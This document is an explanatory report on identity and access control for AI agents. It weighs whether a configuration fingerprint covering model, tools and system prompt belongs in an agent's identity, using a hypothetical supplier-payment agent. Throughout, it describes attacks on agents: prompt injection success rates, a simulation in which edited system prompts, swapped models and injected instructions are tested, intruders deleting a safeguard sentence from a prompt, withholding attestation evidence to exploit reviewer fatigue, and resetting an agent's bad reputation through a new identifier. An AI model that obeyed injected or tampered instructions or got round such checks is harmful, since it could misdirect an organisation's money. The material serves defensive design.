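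Safeguards around the model can lower the rates further. Anthropic tested browser agents in 129 environments, with ten attempts in each. Without safeguards, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Claude Mythos 5 and 3.7% against Opus 5. With a mode that scans what tools return and separately blocks dangerous tool calls, none succeeded against either model. The true rate could still be about 2% of environments, even if the test environments are typical of real ones. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts Anthropic's result with OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) argues that prevention is impossible in general but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. One reader replied that the paper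 behind the impossibility claim is about jailbreaks, and that future models might separate trusted from untrusted text.

These figures partly support the argument against checking, because injections still work and a configuration check detects none of them. But they also show that an agent's exposure depends heavily on its model and safeguards, which operators often choose through settings. On the Gray Swan benchmark, switching from Opus 5 to GPT-5.6 Luna would raise an attacker's chance of success within 15 attempts from 2.0% to 43.9%. A fingerprint that covers the model name and safeguard settings would reveal such a switch, and so help ensure that the agent is still the one whose resistance the company tested.

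### Whether a partial check is worth having

Supporters of checking can reply that a control doesn't have to cover every threat. A company requires a clerk to use a password even though it won't stop her from believing a forged invoice. The principle is reasonable, but it would justify almost any control, so it has to be tested in each case.

Protecting the system prompt achieves little if an intruder can get the same result by putting an instruction in an email. With current models, the email is probably far less effective, because developers train models to give priority to the operator's text. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of users' attempts to override higher-priority instructions. An intruder who rewrites the system prompt gets that priority for their own instructions, although a model may still refuse one that is obviously harmful. As models get better at ignoring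 injected instructions, the system prompt is likely to become a more valuable target.

Another test is whether a simpler control already covers the same threats. For the payment agent, a cap and a list of approved suppliers would cover many of them. But if someone edits the invoice agent's prompt so that its summaries leave out any change to a supplier's bank details, only the configuration check, of the three controls, would detect the edit. The agent makes no forbidden tool call for a rule to block, and its SPIFFE ID is correct.

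The check could also make the company less safe if people rely on it too much. If the finance department removed the cap because it now receives verified fingerprints, a successful injection could cost $50,000 instead of $5,000. ConnectWise's valid signature similarly made a hostile program look trustworthy.

### The Agent Trust Infrastructure simulation

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, tested a configuration check alongside other controls and measured what each one added. Their system has five layers, which they call planes:

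- Identity checks that the agent signed the request with its own key.
- Trust checks that a recognised authority issued the agent's certificate.
- Attestation compares the agent's model, one of its tools and its system prompt with approved versions.
- Policy applies rules to each database read or write.
- Accountability keeps a signed log and blocks nothing.

Identity and Trust do roughly the job of software-only identity here, Attestation is a configuration check, and Policy consists of per-action rules.

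The simulation contains eight organisations, each with five agents that handle student records, but the attack runs used only two. Nguyen and Husain wrote 14 attacks and ran each in five wordings against five models, three times per wording. They started with no defence and added the layers one at a time. A panel of five language models judged whether each attack had been stopped. The table gives the percentage of attempts stopped for the attacks most relevant here and for all 14 together.

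| Attack | No defence | Identity | + Trust | + Attestation | + Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Replaced tool | 79 | 77 | 81 | 100 | 100 |
| Edited system prompt | 27 | 27 | 27 | 100 | 100 |
| Prompt injection | 51 | 53 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| Transaction submitted twice | 15 | 13 | 17 | 15 | 75 |
| Change to another organisation's records | 15 | 19 | 13 | 16 | 71 |
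| All 14 attacks | 43 | 49 | 61 | 76 | 84 |

Attestation raised the overall figure by 15 points, almost entirely through the first three attacks in the table. It made no difference to prompt injection. The Policy rules stopped most of the forbidden transactions, which came from agents whose configuration was in order. This pattern fits the case-by-case comparison and supports the reply that a check can add something useful without covering everything. The models followed the edited prompt in 73% of trials and the injection in 49%, but the two attacks asked for different things, so the gap only suggests that editing the prompt is more effective.

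The overall figures of 43% and 84% depend on which attacks Nguyen and Husain chose, because each attack counts equally. None of the 14 attacks involves poisoned memory, and only one is a standard prompt injection. The same system would have looked worse on a list with more of either. The "stolen certificate" attack tested only a certificate from an unrecognised authority, and Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that the system does not detect a stolen private key.

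Attestation's scores of 100% show mainly that its comparison works, because a mismatch always leads to a refusal. The layer compares the running model with the approved one, hashes the system prompt, and identifies the tool by its module and function names. An edit to the function's code that kept those names would presumably have passed. For the swapped model, the score of zero without Attestation also follows from the test's design, because the replacement, GPT-3.5 Turbo, performed the task normally and there was nothing to refuse.

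No attacker tried to falsify the measurement. The check runs in the same process as the agent, without protected hardware, and Nguyen and Husain say it can't be relied on against someone who controls the machine. It runs only once, when a request first enters the federation, and it examines the agent that receives the request. The bank in the earlier example instead needs evidence about the sender, a customer's agent. Nguyen and Husain have released a software package that exchanges such evidence between organisations, but the results don't come from it, and its reports can be trusted only if whoever controls the sender's machine is honest.

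Some of the other numbers are rough. Results for attacks that no layer targeted varied by 10 to 25 points between runs, which Nguyen and Husain treat as noise. For the edited prompt, they ran only the trials with no defence and with Attestation, and inferred the other columns from how the checks work. Four of the five judges were also models under test. The models tested include GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, which are far behind the models of 2026, so the 52% for prompt injection is not a guide to current agents.

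A simulation also cannot show how often real intruders edit prompts or swap models, which a company needs to know to decide whether the check is worth using. This simulation did not measure how often the check would disrupt legitimate work either, for example by stopping an agent after its operator improves the prompt. Nguyen and Husain found that ordinary tasks succeeded about as often with all the layers on (92%) as with none (91%), but the agents' configuration did not change during those tasks.

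## What happens to the identity when the configuration is edited

When someone edits the payment agent's prompt, its configuration fingerprint changes, and the company has to decide whether the edited agent is still the same principal. No fact about the agent settles this, as with the clerk's employee number, but the choice has consequences at every edit.

### What a stable identifier is for

If every edit creates a new principal and the company edits the payment agent's prompt twice a week, the agent gets 104 new identifiers a year.

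A new principal has no permissions, so after each edit the agent can't pay anyone until somebody grants it access. The company could automatically copy the old permissions to each new identifier, but then an identifier created by an intruder's edit would get them too.

The audit history is also split across identifiers, so an auditor who wants to know what the agent paid Acme last year has to collect the entries for all 104 of them. *ICAN-Deploy* (Qin, Boukhers and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in robots. If a robot's identity changes with each software update, its memories from before and after the update belong to different identities, and someone has to match them up.

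If identity includes the configuration, each edit gives the agent a new identifier, and a service that scores agents on their past conduct loses track of its score, good or bad. An operator whose agent has cheated its customers could therefore add a full stop to the prompt to get a clean record. The same edit would evade revocation at any service that accepts every agent not on a blocklist. It wouldn't work at a service that accepts only approved identifiers, because the new identifier wouldn't be approved.

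Finally, somebody in the company has to be responsible for each agent. With a stable identifier, the company records that person once and updates the record when they change jobs. With 104 identifiers, it has to copy the owner's name to each new one. By the end of the year, 103 of the identifiers belong to configurations that the agent no longer runs. If nobody has removed the permissions from those identifiers, an intruder could restore an old prompt with a known weakness, and the payment system would accept the agent running it.

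The company could link each new identifier to the previous one, so an auditor could follow the chain. But the chain would need its own name, and that name would be a stable identifier.

### Counting the edits

A hypothetical company that has 30 agents and edits each agent's prompt twice a week would create 30 × 2 × 52 = 3,120 new fingerprints a year. If each fingerprint is a new identifier and eight access rules name each agent, the company would have to make 3,120 × 8 = 24,960 rule changes. If the agents keep their identifiers and the company maintains a list of approved fingerprints, it would make 3,120 approvals and no rule changes.

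At two minutes each, the rule changes would take 832 hours, which the company would save by using a stable identifier. Reviewing the edits themselves, at ten minutes each, would take 520 hours under either design.

The ratio between the two totals is the number of rules that name each agent. If the rules name a group instead, such as "agents that may pay suppliers", each edit requires one change to the group's membership, and the two designs need about the same number of changes. The saving also disappears if the eight rules belong to eight services that each keep their own list of approved fingerprints, because the company then needs 24,960 updates again.

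Both totals rise and fall with the number of edits. A company that released its edits in monthly batches would have 360 new fingerprints a year and, if each one got a new identifier, 2,880 rule changes. It could also automate the rule changes, but the program would need permission to rewrite access rules, which would make it an attractive target for intruders.

### Which instructions were in force

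A company that records nothing about configuration avoids this work but will struggle to investigate when something goes wrong. Suppose the payment agent sends $48,000 to a supplier on 3 March, and the log contains only the agent's identifier, the time and the payment. Someone edited the prompt on 2 March and again on 4 March, and the prompt database keeps only the latest text. An investigator can't tell whether the agent disobeyed a limit of $5,000 or followed an instruction that allowed the payment. In the first case, the company should look for a prompt injection or consider another model. In the second, it should find out who wrote the instruction.

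A version history of the prompt helps, but it records when someone saved an edit, and a program that loads its prompt at startup may keep using the old text for days. It is better to put both values in the log entry for each action:

```
time           2026-03-03T10:14:07Z
agent          payment-agent
configuration  sha256:7c41...e09b
action         send_payment supplier=2281 amount=48000
```

The investigator can use the identifier to find everything the agent has done, under any prompt. The fingerprint can be used to find the exact configuration and every other action taken under it, so if the prompt was faulty, the company can list all the payments it may have affected. This works only if the company keeps the configuration text for each fingerprint. That takes little storage, since 3,120 configurations a year at 10 kilobytes each add up to about 31 megabytes.

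The program should compute the logged fingerprint from the instructions it sends at each call. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes an agent whose software treated its persona as an initial setting and left it out of the system prompt from the second turn on. The agent silently stopped acting on the persona, even with 15 turns of earlier conversation in its history. A log that recorded the fingerprint only at the start of the session would have been wrong from the second turn on. Removing a persona did not always change the agent's behaviour this way, since a rich conversation could keep the persona going for a while.

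### One agent with many versions

If the identifier stays the same while the prompt, tools and model change, something else has to make the later agent a continuation of the earlier one. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, base continuity on a recorded line of authorised versions. An agent in their scheme has an identity record, a memory and a "body", which includes its code, prompts and tools. Each of these may change, provided the new version can be traced to the old one and someone with authority approved the change. Applied to the payment agent, their scheme works like this:

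| Event | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | The machine reboots | Same agent |
| Migration | The company moves the agent to another server or model | Same agent, once checks succeed |
| Evolution | An engineer edits the prompt or adds a tool | Same agent, new revision of its body |
| Identity update | The company changes the agent's declared values | Same line of versions, new identity version |
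| Replication | Two copies run from the same saved state | Shared history, but only one may act as the agent unless they coordinate |
| Fork | Another department takes a copy and runs it independently | New agent |

A stable name is not enough when an agent is copied. Two copies of the payment agent have the same identifier, and both might pay the same invoice. To prevent this, Zhao and Zhao's system gives the authorised copy a number and raises it when the agent moves, so that work under the old number is no longer valid. But outside services do not check the number, so a copy with its own working credentials can still act.

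In Zhao and Zhao's tests, an agent kept its identity, memory and task records through changes of machine, model and chat service. They say these results do not establish that the agent behaves the same afterwards. Under their scheme, a change of model is only a move, although it may alter what the agent does more than a new prompt would. "Same agent" here means that the same records and line of authority apply, so the bank still has to ask whether its approval covers the new model.

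*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a worldwide registry that separates identity from behaviour even more strictly. It is an individual Internet-Draft, and Drake's organisation, 1id.com, is among its implementers. Each agent gets a permanent identifier that contains 20 random consonants and carries no information about the agent. The registry records the keys and hardware that prove control of the identifier, but must not record the agent's roles, capabilities or reputation. Editing an agent's prompt therefore changes nothing in the registry. In the May 2026 version, Drake says robots need an identity that persists across software updates, repairs and new assignments, and the October version applies the same principle to autonomous entities generally.

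The draft requires services to use the permanent identifier in audit logs and reputation databases, because an agent's optional readable name may lapse. A service that also tracks the agent's configuration has to store it separately, under the identifier. Nobody can revoke an identity, but any service can refuse to deal with it.

This makes a bad reputation hard to escape only if new identities are hard to get. At Drake's two strongest assurance levels, each identity requires its own physical security chip or token. At the weakest, a software key is enough, so an operator with a bad record could enrol the agent again under a new identity.

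### When a change should count

Even with a stable identifier, the company has to decide which edits should trigger a review or void the agent's existing approval. It could count a change to any byte, only changes to the agent's role, authority or tools, or only changes that alter its results on a fixed set of tests. The table applies each rule to five changes to the payment agent.

| Change | Every byte | Role, authority or tools | Fixed tests |
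|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a spelling mistake | Needless alarm | Ignores it | Usually ignores it |
| Raise the limit to $50,000 | Catches it | Catches it if the reviewer recognises the limit as authority | Catches it if a test invoice exceeds $5,000 |
| Add "Pay invoices marked urgent immediately" | Catches it | May miss it, because the job, limit and tools stay the same | Catches it if the tests include an urgent invoice |
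| Rewrite the prompt in plainer English | Needless alarm if behaviour stays the same | Ignores it, even if behaviour changes | Catches a difference only in the cases tested |
| New weights behind the same model name | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it only if the company repeats the tests on a schedule |

Treating every changed byte as a change of identity requires no judgement, and it misses only changes to things the fingerprint doesn't cover. But it can raise many needless alarms. If 19 out of 20 edits are harmless, 2,964 of the 3,120 alarms in the example are needless. Reviewers would see about 12 alarms each working day and might well start approving edits without reading them.

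A rule based on role, authority and tools produces far fewer alarms, but it is easy to misjudge which changes should count. ICAN-Deploy, the system for robots, hashes the prompt, persona, policies, runtime version and the names of the robot's capabilities. It leaves out the capabilities' version numbers, so an engineer can replace version 1.0.0 of "grasp" with version 1.1.0 without changing the robot's identity. This is meant to avoid certifying the robot again after every update. The identity never changed over 100 trial updates on a simulated arm, but that follows directly from leaving the version numbers out of the hash.

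Qin, Boukhers and colleagues see it as an advantage that a robot certified once can receive new versions under the same certificate. But a new version of "grasp" might grip twice as hard without changing the hash, so an inspector who relied on the hash would not know. Correcting a comma in the prompt, however, would change the hash. The paper is also unclear about prompts, which appear in its formula but not in its list of operations that change the identity.

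Tests measure what the agent does, which is what the company cares about most, but they can easily miss rare cases. If an edit changes how the agent handles one invoice in 100, a test on 50 typical invoices has about a 60% chance (0.99^50) of including none of the affected kind. Tests can also raise false alarms. With 40 independent checks that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 87%. Running 250 trials after every edit to detect moderate changes reliably would take 780,000 runs a year for the 30 agents.

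The company also has to choose what to compare each new version with. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) defines two measures that can give different results. Both use d(s, s′), the distance between two configurations on a scale from 0 to 1. Continuity is 1 − d between a version and the one just before it. Identifiability requires the current version to stay within a tolerance δ of a fixed reference version. Suppose every edit moves the agent 0.02 in the same direction and δ is 0.1. Continuity stays high, at 0.98 for each edit, but the sixth edit puts the agent 0.12 from the reference and outside the tolerance. A company that reviews small edits lightly should therefore compare each version with the last one it reviewed in full.

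*Agent Identity Evals* (2025) proposes ways to measure whether a system remains the same agent over time. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) checks an agent's behaviour against a written contract that covers its mission, values and rules for updates. An authorised update may create a new version of the contract, but a request from an untrusted party must not. The benchmark isn't designed to authenticate the agent, so an impostor's copy could score as well as the original.

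### Fresh evidence or a fresh start

A company can use different rules for different consequences of an edit. It can log every changed byte with almost no effort and reserve more disruptive measures for changes that matter more.

One response to a configuration edit is re-attestation, in which the operator produces new evidence about the agent. A consensus document that followed an international scientific meeting in Singapore in May 2026 recommends it. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of large AI developers and government institutes. The document recommends that model developers signal material changes that trigger re-attestation, such as fine-tuning or a capability upgrade, and that operators re-attest when an agent or its underlying model changes. The agent can keep its identifier because only the evidence is new. The guidance sets no threshold for changes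 to the agent itself, so one company could re-attest after every prompt edit and another only after adding new tools.

The same document points out that some systems create agents for a single task and destroy them soon afterwards, which makes long-lived credentials impractical. A reputation of its own is of little use to such an agent, but the system that creates it still needs an owner and a record of the instructions it gives the agent.

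A harsher measure is to make the agent earn trust again from scratch. One developer designing a ledger that scores agents on their past actions considered using a configuration hash as the agent's identifier. The developer rejected the idea because the agent's memory files changed every session, so the score would never have had time to build up. The final design names each agent by its model family, persona and version number, as in "claude:tarkus-reviewer@v1". A separate optional field holds the configuration hash, which can reveal changes within a version but doesn't affect the score.

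The version number rises only if the agent should have to earn its reputation again. A completely new role, new authority to make decisions or significantly looser constraints meet that test. Prompt tuning, new worked examples and memory updates do not.

Each new version starts with a score of 0.5. Under the usual formula for this kind of score, an agent with g good actions and b bad ones has a score of (1 + g) ÷ (2 + g + b). After 198 good payments and no bad ones, the payment agent would have a score of 0.995. A new version would need 18 good payments in a row to reach 0.95. The developer considered carrying over part of the old score but could find no objective way to decide how much.

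If only one edit in 20 justified a new version, the company with 30 agents would create 156 new identifiers a year instead of 3,120, and make 1,248 rule changes instead of 24,960. But somebody has to decide which edits count, and the engineer who edits the prompt usually wants to keep the agent's score. Raising the payment limit to $50,000 should count because it gives the agent new authority, but it can look like prompt tuning in a list of edits. The finance department has less reason to describe it that way, so it is the better choice to decide. The naming scheme is also inconsistent about model changes, because moving the agent to another company's model always resets its score, while moving it to a newer Claude model does not, however differently the agent behaves.

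## Three ways for access rules to treat configuration

Once the finance department has decided which of the payment agent's configurations it approves, the payment system's access rule should use that decision unless there is a good reason not to. Under all three rules below, the payment system sends at most $5,000 at once and pays only suppliers on the finance department's list, which includes Acme.

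The agent's approved prompt also contains the sentence "Query any invoice that does not clearly describe the work." Suppose an intruder deletes it. Acme then sends an invoice for $4,800 that describes the work only as "services", and the agent sends the payment system a request to pay it.

### Software-only identity

```
allow payment if
    caller.id == "payment-agent"
    and amount <= 5000
    and supplier in approved_suppliers
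otherwise refuse
```

If the agent submits a $3,200 payment to Acme for an ordinary invoice, the payment system checks the SPIFFE ID, the amount and the supplier, and sends the money. It rejects a $48,000 payment, even if someone has raised the limit in the prompt. But it also pays the $4,800 for "services", because none of the three conditions depends on the deleted sentence.

With OAuth, `caller.id` would be a client ID, and the payment system would treat the agent like any other client application. Existing systems would need little change. In a submission to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, described a gap between the fine-grained results that people and agents expect from identity systems and what organisations have put in place so far. A company can use a rule with three simple conditions before that gap closes.

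### Fixed rules outside the model

People who would leave configuration out of access decisions can argue that permissions should rest on fixed rules outside the model, a principle with wide support among security engineers. An instruction such as "be careful with payments" makes a bad payment less likely, but the agent can still request one.

Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) summarises guidance from Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute and three AWS security specialists. They write that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden". In their example, a company instructs an agent to show users only the records they are cleared to see, but someone talks it into revealing others. They would instead run the agent's database query with the user's permissions, so a forbidden record never enters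 the model's input. For tool calls, they recommend a separate policy engine that blocks every call unless a rule allows it. AWS sells security products, but the engines they name, Cedar and Open Policy Agent, are open source.

Felipe Fernandez, chief technology officer of the security supplier Fortinet Federal, gives similar advice in MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight*. "You can't expect the model to protect itself," he says, and he recommends a gateway outside the agent that monitors its inputs and outputs and can cut off its access.

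Project Navi LLC takes the principle further in its response to NIST's concept paper, which deals with software-development agents. It proposes separate containers for an untrusted agent, a hardened broker and a privileged runner. In a payment system built this way, the agent might submit a request, the broker would check it, and only the runner would hold the credentials for sending money. The agent would then have the same access whether or not its prompt was hostile.

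NIST also favours external rules, and its August 2026 post points to two standards that would make them more precise. With Rich Authorization Requests, a token could permit "pay invoice 8812, $3,200, to Acme" instead of payments in general. AuthZEN gives services a common way to consult an external system that makes access decisions. In October, NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, and call for access decisions to be deterministic, so that the same facts always lead to the same decision.

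These principles rule out relying on the prompt to enforce a limit, but a company can accept them fully and still have its payment system check the agent's configuration, including the prompt. A payment system that looks up the configuration's fingerprint in a list of approved ones is also applying a fixed rule outside the model, and the result doesn't depend on what the agent decides to try.

Whether it should do so depends on how much of the agent's job fixed rules can cover. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* compares three ways to process an invoice. An employee checks the invoice against the purchase order, notices unusual details and decides whether to go ahead. Conventional software applies fixed rules and stops when an invoice falls outside them. An agent is somewhere in between, because it can interpret the invoice and related correspondence. If fixed rules could cover all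 of this judgement, the company would have little need for an agent.

The prompt governs the agent's choices within the limits. A reader commenting on NIST's August post made the same objection to relying on permissions, which control what an agent can access but not what it does with that access. With a cap of $5,000 per payment, an agent that makes 20 payments a day can still spend up to $100,000 a day at its own discretion. A daily cap would reduce this amount but would also stop legitimate payments on busy days.

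Monitoring could catch some of the bad payments. According to Help Net Security, Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend collecting at least 30 days of data on an agent's normal behaviour before tuning the rules that detect anomalies. If the company edits the prompt twice a week, those 30 days will include eight or nine edits, so the data will mix the behaviour of many versions. Analysts could separate the versions if each log entry included the configuration fingerprint, even if the company's access rules ignore it.

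### Configuration as identifier

```
allow payment if
    caller.id == "payment-agent/7c41...e09b"
    and amount <= 5000
    and supplier in approved_suppliers
otherwise refuse
```

The last part of the name is the fingerprint, and the identity system issues a credential under this name only after verifying the configuration. The payment system pays the ordinary $3,200 invoice as before. After the intruder's edit, the agent can get a credential only under a different name, so the payment system refuses to pay the $4,800. It would also refuse to pay any other amount, including the $3,200, until someone restored the old prompt or changed the rule.

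The argument for this design is that the finance department entrusted the company's money to an agent that pays routine invoices and queries doubtful ones, not to a container image. If a manager gives a human clerk new instructions, the clerk is still the same accountable person and can object to a bad instruction. If someone replaces the payment agent's instructions, much less stays the same, since the invoice agent runs on the same image and model. The reason for granting the permission may then no longer apply.

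The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), submitted to NIST, makes the related argument that an agent's identity is incomplete without its "verified behavioral safety posture". It proposes requiring agents to hold a behavioural safety certificate before acting in sensitive contexts. Such a certificate describes how the agent behaved under the configuration the certifier tested. If the company attached it to the name "payment-agent" alone, it would remain valid after a configuration edit that made the agent unsafe, so the certificate should include the fingerprint of the tested configuration.

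The argument from purpose is partly right, but a fingerprint is a poor measure of purpose. Correcting a spelling mistake in the configuration changes the fingerprint and ends the agent's permissions, even though its purpose is the same. A false note in the agent's memory can change its purpose without changing its name. The company could record the purpose in words instead. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* recommends a registry that lists each agent's purpose, owner, permitted tools and level of risk. A reviewer can read "pays supplier invoices of up to $5,000" and judge whether the agent should have the permission, which nobody can do from a fingerprint.

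### Separate accounts for separate roles

A company can separate the two agents' permissions without hashing anything, by giving each its own account. Fernandez recommends dividing work among agents in this way and giving each only the privileges it needs. Entrust's *Agentic AI Reference Architecture* organises the accounts by having the company first define a template for each class of agent, with its purpose, permissions, access conditions and owner, and then give every running instance its own identity. Entrust sells identity products, but a company could do this with the Kubernetes service accounts it already has.

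Separate accounts can also reduce a risk that a fingerprint doesn't affect. Rittenhouse and Johnson warn against giving one agent access to sensitive data, a way to communicate with the outside world and exposure to untrusted content. An agent that reads suppliers' emails, knows their bank details and sends payments has all three. The company could have the invoice agent read the emails and pass only a supplier number, an amount and a purchase order number to the payment agent. The payment agent wouldn't see instructions hidden in an email, but they could still make the invoice agent pass on the wrong amount.

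Separate accounts are therefore enough to tell the two agents apart, and the argument from purpose gives no reason to add a hash for that. But an account does not show whether its agent still performs its role. The payment agent runs whatever prompt is in the database under the same account, so the payment system would still send the $4,800. Another comment under NIST's post raises the same problem with tools, which an agent can change mid-task while its key stays the same.

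If a company wants to detect such changes, it can include the fingerprint in the name or check it as an attribute. Including it in the name has one advantage, a safer default. Suppose eight services accept requests from the payment agent, and the developers of one forget to add a condition about configuration. If the fingerprint is an attribute, that service will accept the agent with any prompt. If the fingerprint is in the name, the service will refuse an agent whose configuration has changed, as long as its rule compares the whole name and doesn't accept everything that begins with "payment-agent".

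The disadvantages are the broken history and the extra rule changes after every edit, which matter least for agents that last only one task.

### Configuration as attribute

```
if caller.id != "payment-agent":         refuse
if amount > 5000:                        refuse
if supplier not in approved_suppliers:   refuse
if unchecked_today + amount <= 500:      allow
if evidence is missing:                  hold for the finance manager
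if evidence.fingerprint in approved:     allow
otherwise:                               refuse and alert
```

This rule requires an approved fingerprint only for riskier payments. `unchecked_today` is the total the payment system has paid that day without checking the configuration. The payment system pays the $3,200 invoice because the evidence contains an approved fingerprint. It rejects the $4,800 payment and alerts the security team because the fingerprint belongs to the edited prompt.

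A $300 payment goes through under any prompt if it is the first of the day. The limit on the daily total is necessary because an agent with an edited prompt could otherwise split $4,800 into ten payments of $480. Even with this limit, the company could lose up to $500 a day, or $125,000 over 250 working days if nobody noticed. The benefit is that small payments continue when the evidence is unavailable or a new prompt is waiting for approval.

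An action can be risky even if it moves no money. Changing a supplier's bank details, for example, redirects every later payment meant for that supplier, so a company that lets the agent do this should always require evidence.

The line about missing evidence needs the most care. If the payment system allowed payments without evidence, an intruder could defeat the check by sending none. If it refused them, a failure of the evidence service would stop nearly all payments, and a service that works 99.9% of the time is down for about nine hours a year. Holding the payment for a person to review avoids both problems but takes up that person's time. In MeriTalk's report, a Customs and Border Protection official argues that a human must always be involved, while an Agriculture Department official doubts that agencies have enough staff to check every step.

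People who get too many requests also stop reading them. NIST compares this to a known attack in which someone sends a user repeated login prompts until the user approves one without thinking. An intruder who has edited the payment agent's prompt could exploit this by withholding the evidence, so that payments go to the finance manager without setting off an alert. The manager should therefore see that the evidence is missing, along with the original invoice and the agent's summary. If other agents' evidence is arriving normally, the payment system could also suspend the payment agent after a few requests without evidence.

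The table applies the three rules to more requests. All the payments are to Acme, and the payment system has made no unchecked payments that day.

| Request | Software-only | As identifier | As attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,200, approved prompt | Paid | Paid | Paid |
| $3,200, approved prompt, evidence service down | Paid | Refused once the agent's credential expires | Held |
| $3,200, after a spelling correction that nobody has approved | Paid | Refused | Refused |
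| $300, after the intruder's edit | Paid | Refused | Paid |
| $4,800, after the intruder's edit | Paid | Refused | Refused |
| $4,800, approved prompt, instructions hidden in an email | Paid | Paid | Paid |
| $48,000, any prompt | Refused | Refused | Refused |

Configuration as identifier and configuration as attribute give different results only for the small payment and during the outage. A company that included the fingerprint in the name could safely make the same exceptions only if part of the name stayed the same after an edit, and that part would in effect be a stable identifier.

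### Claude Tag and other products

Claude Tag is Anthropic's assistant for shared workspaces, where a team can give it tasks in a channel. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Tag gives AI agents independent identities* reports that each private channel has its own Claude identity, while public channels share one identity for the whole workspace. Administrators choose the code repositories, tools, API keys, skills and plugins that Claude can use in a channel, and can add instructions for that channel. They can revoke all of an identity's permissions at once by disabling it. In direct messages, Claude uses the user's account and permissions.

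This is close to having separate accounts for separate roles. Whatever its instructions, Claude in a legal channel can't open engineering resources unless an administrator has granted access. Administrators set the instructions and permissions in the same place, but Help Net Security doesn't report any rule that makes the permissions depend on the instructions, or whether editing the instructions changes the identity. Since each identity belongs to a channel or a workspace, and administrators adjust the settings there, the identity seems more likely to stay the same.

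If so, a company that ran its payment agent in a private finance channel would have software-only identity, plus some control over who can edit the instructions. Editing the channel's instructions would require administrator rights, not just write access to an ordinary prompt database. But an administrator could change both the instructions and the permissions, so the company would have to add its own rule if it wanted two people to approve such changes.

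Public channels are harder to audit. Claude acts under the same identity in two public channels even if their instructions differ, so the log of a connected service might not show which instructions applied. Claude Tag keeps its own log of tasks, memory updates and network requests, which could help an investigator match an action to a channel.

With Claude Tag's channel identities, a channel member who has no access to a repository can ask Claude to read it, if the channel's settings allow Claude to. Anthropic plans an option that would let Claude act only if both the channel's permissions and the user's own permissions allowed the action. An access rule would then check the user's permissions, which can change, alongside the agent's stable identity. A rule could check the agent's configuration in the same way, though Anthropic's reported plans don't include this.

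Other products and designs also focus on software and permissions. In Infosys' architecture, attestation covers the code image and the platform. Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform combines runtime controls with optional hardware monitoring, according to *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026). A company could use either with any of the three access rules, but would have to add its own check on the system prompt.

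### What NIST heard, and who is advising it

NIST received about 650 emailed responses to a concept paper in which it asked what metadata an agent's identity needs. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, said at a conference that respondents disagreed about whether to create new standards for agents or adapt existing ones, and that the larger group preferred to adapt (Biometric Update, *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*). Although this preference wasn't specifically about system prompts, it favours designs with a stable identifier, because OAuth and SPIFFE already provide one and tokens can carry additional claims.

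NIST has since widened the project from agents inside companies to include consumers' agents. A bank doesn't control consumers' agents, so verified facts about their configuration would be more useful to it than the same facts about its own agents. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, says that a summary of the comments has been published and invites feedback on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies must now use for AI.) NIST plans to follow the October principles with demonstrations and a practice guide, and acknowledges that current technology doesn't meet all ten principles.

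*Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, comes fairly close to treating configuration as an attribute. It recommends short-lived identities tied to verifiable claims, such as a signature of the agent's current code and model, and a new check at each critical operation. These examples leave out the system prompt, but a company could add the prompt's fingerprint as another claim. The payment system would check it at the same point, before sending the money.

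SpruceID (2026), which sells identity products, told NIST that every agent should have a unique identifier and a separate set of capabilities. In a blog post about its submission, SpruceID argues that the identity should persist and be tied to the agent's hardware, software and owner, while its capabilities should be temporary and limited to a task. The payment agent might keep its identity for years but receive permission to pay a particular batch of invoices for one hour. This favours a stable identifier, though SpruceID doesn't list the prompt among the things the identity is tied to. The company could still check the prompt by issuing the one-hour permission only to an agent with an approved fingerprint. The payment system then wouldn't need a list of fingerprints, but an edit made after the permission was granted could go unnoticed for up to an hour.

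1Password argues that a fixed policy can become out of date as soon as an agent interprets a situation and takes its next action. It recommends assuming that an agent may already be compromised and applying policy close to each action. For the payment agent, this means checking every payment, as all three rules do, and removing the hour in which an old approval still counts. Both companies sell identity products and would benefit if every agent needed one, but that doesn't explain why they disagree about timing. The choice depends on how much the company running the agent could lose in an hour and how much delay it can accept on each payment.
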